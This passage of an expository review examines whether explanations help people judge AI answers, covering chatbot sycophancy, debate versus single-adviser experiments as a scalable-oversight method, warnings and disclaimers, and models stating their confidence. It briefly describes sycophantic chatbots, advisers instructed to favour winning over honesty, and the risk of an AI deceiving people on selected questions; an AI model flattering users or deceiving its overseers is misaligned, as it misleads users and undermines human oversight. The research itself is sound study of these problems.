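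Users might also allow for the slant, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that their participants did. A user who expects about 60% of a chatbot's points to favour her will not take that share as a sign that she is right, but she will be misled if the chatbot becomes more sycophantic than she expects. In support of the idea that users allow for the slant, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their first leaning after an ordinary chat than people who used it less. However, participants in the political experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, so they could not have corrected for the slant.

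A chatbot's choice of facts seems to affect people's beliefs more than its compliments do. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some chatbots present facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts contributed most to making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation contributed most to people's enjoyment of the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than how much the chatbot agreed with them, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Removing only the flattery may therefore make a chatbot less pleasant to use without making it much less misleading.

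Users have some influence over which reasons they get. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, but scores 24 percentage points higher when the user expressed the same claim in another form. "Do wifi routers cause headaches?" should therefore get a more balanced answer than "I think my router is giving me headaches." Asking why routers cause headaches, as the man in the earlier example did, may not help as much.

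## Whether hearing both sides helps people who already hold a firm view

A balanced answer may do little to help someone who already holds a firm view, because they can accept the half they agree with and dismiss the rest. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with advice from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When one system supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time.

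Much of the research on this problem uses debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and reply to each other's explanations, and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that a false answer will be harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters pick that answer at random, so the adviser is right about half the time. This lets them study roughly as many wrong answers as right ones, but it also makes the adviser much less reliable than most chatbots.

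### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared the two designs among people with firm opinions about COVID-19. They chose 68 people from a survey of 650 Americans: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Participants judged factual claims, for example that surgical masks stop airborne germs better than homemade cloth ones. They said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. GPT-4o played the advisers. It could cite accurate and misleading web pages, and the researchers told it to put winning ahead of honesty. Each design produced 448 sessions.

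| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups became about seven points more accurate after a debate. After talking to a single adviser, sceptics also became somewhat more accurate, but mainstream judges became less accurate.

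Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. They corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions in both formats. Across all judges, the paper's figures imply that judges corrected about 45% of their wrong answers in either format, but gave up 31% of their right answers with a single adviser and 15% after a debate.

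Debate was no better than a single adviser at correcting confident mistakes, though it seems to have stopped people from being talked out of correct answers. Judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer corrected it 33.3% of the time after a debate and 41.9% of the time after talking to a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. When their confidence was below 40%, they corrected 61.5% of their mistakes after a debate.

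Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. The 0.335 score is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two designs at random. All 68 participants talked to single advisers first. The researchers then picked 51 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of the debates' advantage may therefore come from having better judges with more practice. The two groups also began with similar accuracy, so their general views about COVID-19 probably had little to do with most of their mistakes.

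In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tied the questions more closely to what people believed. They asked about little-known developments in science and technology. Roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant then judged a more specific claim about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, supplied the arguments.

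Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who talked to a single adviser. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below 50%, so its accuracy would also have risen if people had found both arguments equally convincing and guessed. The final 57.6% was 53 of 92 people, which is not clearly better than guessing. People who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than confident people, though this difference may also be due to chance.

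### An adviser that is usually right

Chatbot users rarely face an adviser that is wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, therefore tested people who knew their adviser was usually right. Few participants knew anything about the questions, so the firm view they held was about the AI.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. Half of them then read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers. After that, everyone could question it freely and ask which answer it would give.

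People who had read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for people who had not. The difference was not statistically significant. Someone who accepted GPT-3.5's answer every time would have got 75% right.

The arguments helped when GPT-3.5 was wrong, according to an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. Overall accuracy was four points higher with the arguments, and GPT-3.5 was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the arguments raised accuracy on those questions by about 16 points if they did no harm on the rest. A gain of 24 points there would imply a loss of almost 3 points where GPT-3.5 was right, but Recchia and colleagues found no clear loss of this kind. Even with this help, the two groups together answered only 72 of the 192 questions correctly when GPT-3.5 had been wrong.

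Reading both arguments also made people more cautious about GPT-3.5's answers in general. Between their first and final judgments, the odds people gave that its answer was right grew about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. Someone who started at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would help people respond differently to right and wrong answers, but they found no significant effect when they tested this.

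Because GPT-3.5 was usually right, the extra caution worsened people's Brier scores, from 0.329 without the arguments to 0.376 with them. (These scores are surprisingly high for people who were right about 70% of the time. The researchers probably added up the errors on both answers, as some versions of the score do, so the numbers are not comparable with those from the COVID-19 experiment.)

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

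Another possible remedy is for people to look for evidence themselves. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually right. Half of them also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

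The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts who examined the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", concluded that the answer must be correct and considered giving it a probability of 100%.

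Finding no contrary evidence justifies some extra confidence, but often not much. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up apparent contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right and the search finds nothing against it, the chance rises to about 80%. Someone who becomes almost certain has overlooked how often the search would miss a mistake.

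Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, but automation bias could have contributed too. Ten people recruited separately did the same research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Nearly everyone who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to its own 75%, which suggests that they mostly adopted its answers.

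### When hearing both sides pays

The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they compared two-sided explanations with different baselines. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right half the time scores 50%, which is easy to beat, but following one that is right three times in four scores 75%, which neither group reached in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method such as debate had helped human judges more than a leading AI model that argued for the answer it thought was right.

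A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that hearing both sides raises people's accuracy by 20 points on questions the AI gets wrong and lowers it by 5 points on questions it gets right. If the AI gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, people gain 6 correct answers and lose 3.5. If it gets only 10 wrong, they gain 2 and lose 4.5. In general, hearing both sides pays when

e × G > (1 − e) × L

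where e is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, G is the gain in accuracy on those questions, and L is the loss on the others. This is the same as saying that e must be greater than L / (G + L), which in the example is 5 / 25, or 20%.

The COVID-19 experiment gives real values for G and L. With a single adviser, judges were correct in about 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 37% where it was wrong. After a debate, they were correct 70% of the time. Debate therefore raised accuracy by about 33 percentage points compared with a wrong adviser and lowered it by about 14 compared with a right one, so it improves accuracy overall only if the adviser is wrong more than about 30% of the time. The table applies these results to advisers of different quality.

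| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy with the single adviser | Accuracy after a debate | Accuracy from always following the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

The table is based on the assumption that people would treat a more accurate adviser the same way. They would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and harm them when it was wrong. But the experiment that seems to favour debate most strongly might well have favoured the single adviser if that adviser had been as accurate as GPT-4 was on the law and medicine questions.

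The loss may be smaller if people can also see the AI's own answer. In the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, the two-sided explanation came without a verdict and helped overall only if the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues could still ask GPT-3.5 for its answer. They gained 16 to 24 points when it was wrong and lost no more than 3 when it was right, so reading both arguments would help overall if GPT-3.5 was wrong more than about 10% of the time, and possibly even if it was wrong less often. This estimate is rough, since the overall benefit could have been due to chance, but it suggests that people should get both the verdict and the opposing case.

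The quality of the arguments may also explain some of the disagreement. The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources and rebut each other over three rounds, whereas GPT-3.5 made one argument for each answer, with no replies. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They point to earlier reading comprehension experiments in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge.

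### What happens as models improve

As models make fewer mistakes, hearing both sides of every answer becomes harder to justify. Suppose it raises people's accuracy by 20 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong on 5% of questions, people would end up with about 4 fewer correct answers per 100. Hearing both sides could still be worthwhile at that error rate if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is easily true of advice on whether two drugs are safe to take together, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.

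The gain may also shrink. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had answered correctly although GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had noticed it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave, or both. A more consistent model would give people fewer such chances to find the right answer. If the gain fell from 20 points to 10 and the loss stayed at 5, hearing both sides would help on balance only if the model was wrong more than a third of the time.

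People's own knowledge will be less useful too. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people who sent the model fewer messages were more often right on general knowledge questions. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works only as long as people know things that the model does not.

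However, an AI system could be right about nearly everything and still mislead people on the few questions where it had a reason to deceive them, which is the danger that debate was designed to address. For those questions, an adviser that is right half the time may be a fairer test than one that is right 75% of the time.

One compromise is to present both sides only when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 questions wrong and marks 10 of its answers as doubtful, 4 of which are wrong. The error rate among the doubtful answers is 40%, well above the 20% at which hearing both sides starts to help in the example. People would get about half a correct answer more per 100 questions if they heard both sides on those 10 alone, compared with about 4 fewer if they heard both sides on all 100.

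In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a brief explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 questions in the final test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. The study compared this help only with no help, so it does not show whether two answers are better than one.

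The model's confidence was also a poor predictor of its mistakes. GPT-5-mini was wrong while most people were right on only 8.9% of a wider set of questions, and Xu and colleagues could not reliably identify these questions from its confidence. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

People who saw two answers tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. Showing the answers in random order would stop this habit from favouring the model's first choice, but it would also hide which answer the model rated more likely.

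## Whether explaining how AI works lowers excessive expectations

A developer can also tell people, before they use a system, how it works, what it does badly or how often it is wrong. People who expect less of a system may check all its answers more carefully, so one such explanation could partly replace separate counter-explanations for each answer.

Some people expect a lot of AI without evidence. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, attributed to an AI system, astrology and a personality test. Participants rated the AI predictions about as valid as those from the personality test, and about two-thirds of a point more valid than the astrological ones on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and people who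 thought more analytically were not clearly harder to convince. If such expectations do not come from a theory of how AI works, learning how it works may not change them.

### An email assistant that was right half the time

Several years before chatbots became common, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) ran a test, reported in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. People in pilot tests had expected it to work about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint users.

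They then designed three ways to prepare people. A gauge showed that the assistant was 50% accurate. An explanation described how the assistant checked each sentence separately for phrases typical of meeting requests, with four examples, including one in which it missed "Can we discuss in the morning?" A slider let people choose between fewer highlights, with more missed requests, and more highlights, with more false alarms.

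The first study recruited 150 people, of whom 116 passed an attention check. Those who saw the gauge expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% for those who did not. The gauge clearly lowered expectations, but those who saw it still expected 18 points more than the figure they had just read.

All the participants who did not see the gauge had seen the explanation, and some had also used the slider. Their average expectation had been about 74% beforehand, so it seems to have risen after they learned how the assistant worked. Kocielnik and colleagues report no test of this rise, and they worded the question slightly differently the second time. The explanation made people feel that they understood the assistant better (5.90 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale), but the researchers did not check whether people could predict its mistakes.

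The second study recruited 400 people and analysed data from 325 of them. Each participant dealt with 20 emails using one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right about 10 of the emails, but they made different mistakes.

| Version | False alarms | Missed requests | Accuracy as users judged it afterwards | Willingness to use it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights more | 8 | 2 | 71% | 5.65 |
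| Highlights less | 2 | 8 | 58% | 5.12 |

Users probably preferred the first version because ignoring a wrong highlight takes almost no effort, while they have to add a missed request to the calendar by hand. Their rating of 71% may have been accurate, since the scale ran from "never" to "always" correctly detecting meetings and this version found five of the seven requests, which is 71%. The second version found five of 13, or 38%, but people still rated it at 58%. Using a system for 20 emails therefore did not fully correct their expectations of it.

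Together, the three kinds of preparation (a slider, a gauge and an explanation) made people more willing to use the second version (5.23, versus 4.56 without preparation). They had no clear effect on willingness to use the first, which had disappointed people less. When Kocielnik and colleagues analyzed each kind separately, the slider had a significant effect, the gauge had a weaker and less certain one, and the explanation had no significant effect. They had assigned the two versions at random, so the slider apparently did not change how the assistant worked, and a feeling of control may have been enough to make people more willing to use it.

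Willingness to use a product does not show that people use it well, though it matters to the company that sells it. Prepared users handled the emails no more accurately or quickly than unprepared ones. They had spent an average of only about 15 seconds looking at the gauge, explanation or slider, which may be as much attention as most people would give one.

### Faith in a system that did not exist

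A thoroughly negative report might lower expectations more than a modest accuracy figure, which lowers them only partly. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tested this in *AI enhances our performance* (2023) with 64 people, who had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the session, participants believed that an AI system was adjusting the pace of the task to their stress level, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers. There was no AI system. The researchers told 31 participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable, had made performance worse and had raised stress.

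People expected the AI to help whichever description they had read. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct letters out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Their real scores were 90.1% and 89.4%, or about 180 and 179 letters. They also responded about 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on. These small gains are a placebo effect, an improvement that comes from expecting help, so lowering people's expectations of a system could slightly worsen their performance.

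The negative description may have had so little effect partly because many people did not take it in. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people only the negative description and asked how well they expected to do. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue.

| Expectation of the task with the AI | Did not have to show understanding | Had to show understanding |
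|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1–7, where 4 is neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (0–100, where 50 is neutral) | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Extra letters right, out of 200 | 20.2 | 2.7 |

People who had to show that they understood the description expected much less of the AI, and the 2.7 extra letters they expected with its help could be due to chance. But they had just read that the system made people perform worse, so even expecting no effect was optimistic. They also expected to be faster with it. A warning can lower expectations considerably if people understand it, though companies rarely test users on the warnings in their products.

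Some participants may have doubted what the researchers told them. After the laboratory study, only 27 of the 64 said they had fully believed in the system. That makes it harder to tell whether the others had faith in AI generally or were guessing what the experiment was about.

### Learning that a chatbot predicts the next word

Introductions to chatbots often start by explaining that chatbots write by repeatedly predicting the next word. This explanation might make a fluent answer less impressive, because it suggests that a chatbot can produce a convincing sentence without checking whether it is true.

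Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a video of this kind in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist AI knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions.

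People who watched the machine video did not attribute fewer mental abilities, such as remembering or having intentions, to language models than people who watched no video. But they felt more positive about the models (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). An explanation meant to demystify a technology can therefore make people more comfortable with it. Only the companion video changed beliefs about mental abilities, and it led people to attribute more of them to the models.

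Nine months later, the researchers tested whether the same videos affected behaviour in a new sample. The 604 participants answered eight obscure factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer started with the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but later mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

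| Participants | Chose Theta's answer, overall | When it was consistent | When it contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the machine video | 75.1% | 87.3% | 57.1% |
| All groups together | 75.5% | 85.2% | 62.3% |

None of the videos significantly changed how often people chose Theta's answer overall. But people who watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions than the other groups did, a statistically significant difference. They seem to have read the answers more critically without becoming more suspicious of well-written ones.

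Watching for contradictions could not have helped participants in this experiment. Chen and colleagues made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers, so a contradiction was no evidence that Theta's main answer was wrong. Outside the laboratory, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers, so noticing them should help. But there is no sign that the video helped people when Theta's wrong answers were consistent.

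### Trusting AI less but believing the article

A more direct approach is to explain why AI-written text can mislead. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tried this in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone.

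In the first experiment, some people read an inoculation before the article, which explained that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and can produce false statements. Others saw ChatGPT's own notice after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The inoculation lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but the notice had no significant effect on it. Neither reduced the article's influence, which the researchers measured by how far people agreed, for example, that lower taxes on companies would benefit all of society.

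People can evidently distrust AI in general and still accept what it has just told them. One likely reason is that readers paid little attention to who wrote the article. It was about as persuasive when the byline named a human, Alex Kennedy, as when it named ChatGPT. If readers judge an argument by its content, lowering their opinion of its author will not make the argument much less persuasive.

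Spearing and colleagues suspected that the warned readers did not know enough economics to find the flaws, so they added a refutation in the second experiment. The new article cited made-up evidence, such as a claim that a professor had shown tax incentives increased innovation by 30%. The inoculation was longer and warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and experts. The refutation came after the article and was only 77 words long. It reported that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined the main criticisms of the theory.

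| Explanation | Reduction in the article's influence (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation before the article | 0.25 | No |
| Refutation after the article | 0.36 | Yes |
| Both | about 0.65 | Yes |

(The last figure is calculated from the test results in the paper.) Only people given both explanations had views statistically indistinguishable from those of a group that had never read the misleading article. This is weak evidence that the article's influence had disappeared completely, because a small remaining effect would have been hard to detect.

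The inoculation may have had an effect on its own. That effect narrowly missed significance, but it did not differ significantly from the effect of the refutation, and the effect of both together is close to the sum of the two separate effects. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the inoculation worked because the refutation supported it, but the results fit equally well with two modest effects that add up.

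The refutation had an advantage because it told people that this particular article was misleading. But someone has to discover that an article is misleading before anyone can write a refutation, whereas the same inoculation can go in front of any AI-generated text, including accurate text. Every test article in these experiments was misleading, so the experiments cannot show whether the inoculation helped people tell accurate information from misleading information or would have made them doubt both.

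### A tutor that stated its goals

Explanations of a system can also raise expectations. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues studied 199 computer science students at a Canadian university who used a GPT-4 tutor for a database assignment in spring 2024. Before using it, some students read a summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, such as offering hints but no direct solutions. Others read the researchers' full instructions to the tutor, and a third group read an unrelated text. Separately, for about half of the students, the tutor's replies ended with a disclaimer telling them to check its accuracy.

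Students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The question was hard and the tutor often handled it badly. On average, revising lowered their marks by 0.10 out of 1, yet their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Before the experiment, their average agreement that chatbots give accurate and reliable responses was only 3.15 out of 7.

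Reading about the tutor's goals, in either form, raised students' ratings of how helpful it would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for students who read the unrelated text. After using the tutor, students who had read about its goals lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, and the others by 0.83. Readers can easily take a statement of what a system is for as a promise that it does those things well. But students who had read the full instructions gained less unjustified confidence in their answers than students who had read the unrelated text, so the added detail may have helped.

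The disclaimers seem to have worked better than the goal statements. Students who saw them lost 0.05 of a mark on average, compared with 0.14 for those who did not, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Those who saw the disclaimers also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor. Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers may reduce overreliance and recommend them as an easy precaution.

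Differences in how the disclaimers were presented may explain why this result differs from the economics experiments, in which ChatGPT's notice had no effect. The tutor repeated its disclaimer throughout the conversation, when students were deciding what to do with its advice, and they had lecture notes to check it against. Readers of the economics article saw one notice after they had finished reading and had no easy way to act on it. Another possible explanation is that the researchers produced the disclaimers by changing the tutor's instructions, which could have altered the rest of its answers too.

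Outside an experiment, many people never see a developer's explanation. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research a food ingredient and plan a day out. Most had worked out their own ways of asking questions by trial and error, and some had picked up ideas from friends or social media. None mentioned using guidance from a chatbot's developer.

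Seeing Copilot fail did not necessarily lower participants' expectations either. When it did not return what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for asking badly. Someone who thinks this way can see a system fail repeatedly and conclude only that she needs to learn to use it better. Participants also trusted answers more when they came with citations, but felt no need to open the citations.

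### Limits that go out of date

An expectation that is too high for one version of a system can be too low for the next. The people who saw the gauge in the email study overrated the assistant by 18 points. If a new version were 90% accurate and their expectations stayed the same, they would underrate it by 22 points. Reminding them of the old version's mistakes would then make their expectations less accurate.

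Several of the AI limits described in these experiments are already out of date. The email assistant overlooked "Can we discuss in the morning?" because the sentence had too few typical phrases, but a current chatbot would easily recognise the request. The first inoculation in the economics experiments described AI systems as only as accurate as the human-generated data behind them. That is no longer true in general, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no human had proved. The inoculation also described AI as unable to tell accurate from inaccurate information while writing. This is now too sweeping, since many systems look things up or test their results before they answer.

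Other statements are still true but can mislead people. Chatbots still produce text one piece at a time, but someone who hears that they "only predict the next word" may conclude that they cannot do mathematics. Specific warnings are more informative than vague ones but go out of date sooner. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes will remain true as long as ChatGPT makes any, because the notice doesn't specify how many or on which tasks.

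An outdated warning does more harm the better the system becomes. Suppose a warning leads someone to reject a quarter of an AI system's yes-or-no answers, and she cannot tell which ones are wrong. If the system is right half the time, she loses nothing, because she has a 50% chance of being right either way. If the system is right 95% of the time, she scores 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 72.5%, instead of the 95% she would have scored by accepting every answer.

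People do not automatically raise their expectations as AI systems improve. In the two studies by Chen and colleagues, participants rated language models' cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, on a 7-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, though the researchers screened participants slightly differently the second time, which could explain some of the fall.

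Forecasts have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have worked quite well. His own March 2025 article, which critics accused of repeating the industry's hype, also underestimated progress.

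On this evidence, an explanation that simply made people expect less of AI would have made most forecasts worse. But predicting what the best systems will be able to do in the future is different from judging whether a particular system's answer is right today, and the same person can get both wrong in opposite directions. An accountant in 2025 might have been sure that AI would not be able to prepare a company's tax return for another decade, and still have copied a wrong tax rate from a chatbot the same day. Todd's comparison therefore does not show that people trust individual answers too little, nor does the database students' misplaced confidence show that AI progress will disappoint.

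A useful explanation would therefore include how often a particular version of the system gets a particular kind of task right, and the date of the latest measurement. Many students in the database course wanted such information, including statistics on the tutor's accuracy. Results from the email gauge suggest that an accuracy figure only partly lowers excessive expectations, but developers can update it when the system changes. Even an up-to-date average does not show which answers are wrong, and one student also asked for a confidence percentage with each answer.

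## Whether an answer's own explanation can show how likely it is to be right

A confidence percentage with each answer, like the one the database student asked for, would show people which answers to check. An explanation could do the same in words by starting with "I'm sure" or "I'm not sure". This works only if the model can distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones and its wording makes the difference clear to readers.

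### What the model can tell and what readers can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in experiments with 301 people. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these numbers. They read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

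The researchers compared the two sets of estimates in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, then averages how far the confidence in each group is from the share of answers that were right:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose someone gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60 are right. She gives each of another 100 a 60% chance, and 50 are right. She is off by 30 points on the first group and 10 on the second. The groups are the same size, so her error is the average, 20 points or 0.20. The calibration gap is the amount by which readers' error exceeds the model's.

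The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus its readers' AUC.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of wording matched to the model's confidence |
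|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much more accurately, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

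On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which brought in many hard ones. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overrated it here. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on whether readers were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

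Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound too sure. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also commit to an answer first and then produce whatever text best fits it, much as people find new reasons to like a car they have just bought.

### Longer explanations and less certain ones

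In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that said the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement of confidence. The wording strongly affected trust in the intended direction, with people trusting "I am sure" most and "I am not sure" least.

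The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers afterwards kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit the confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Matched wording closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap (last column of the table). It also narrowed the calibration gap for all three models, and readers of GPT-4o mini were better calibrated than the model.

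Nobody in the study used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-off points they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers still had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. The benefit might fade if people stop noticing a phrase that opens every answer.

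Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its reasons worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that when a moving cart sticks to a stationary one, both then have the same velocity. But when it was told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled reason and ended by endorsing a different answer. Steyvers and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 81 people, in which the models reworded their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped about as much as before, so the benefit does not seem to depend on inventing new reasons for doubt.

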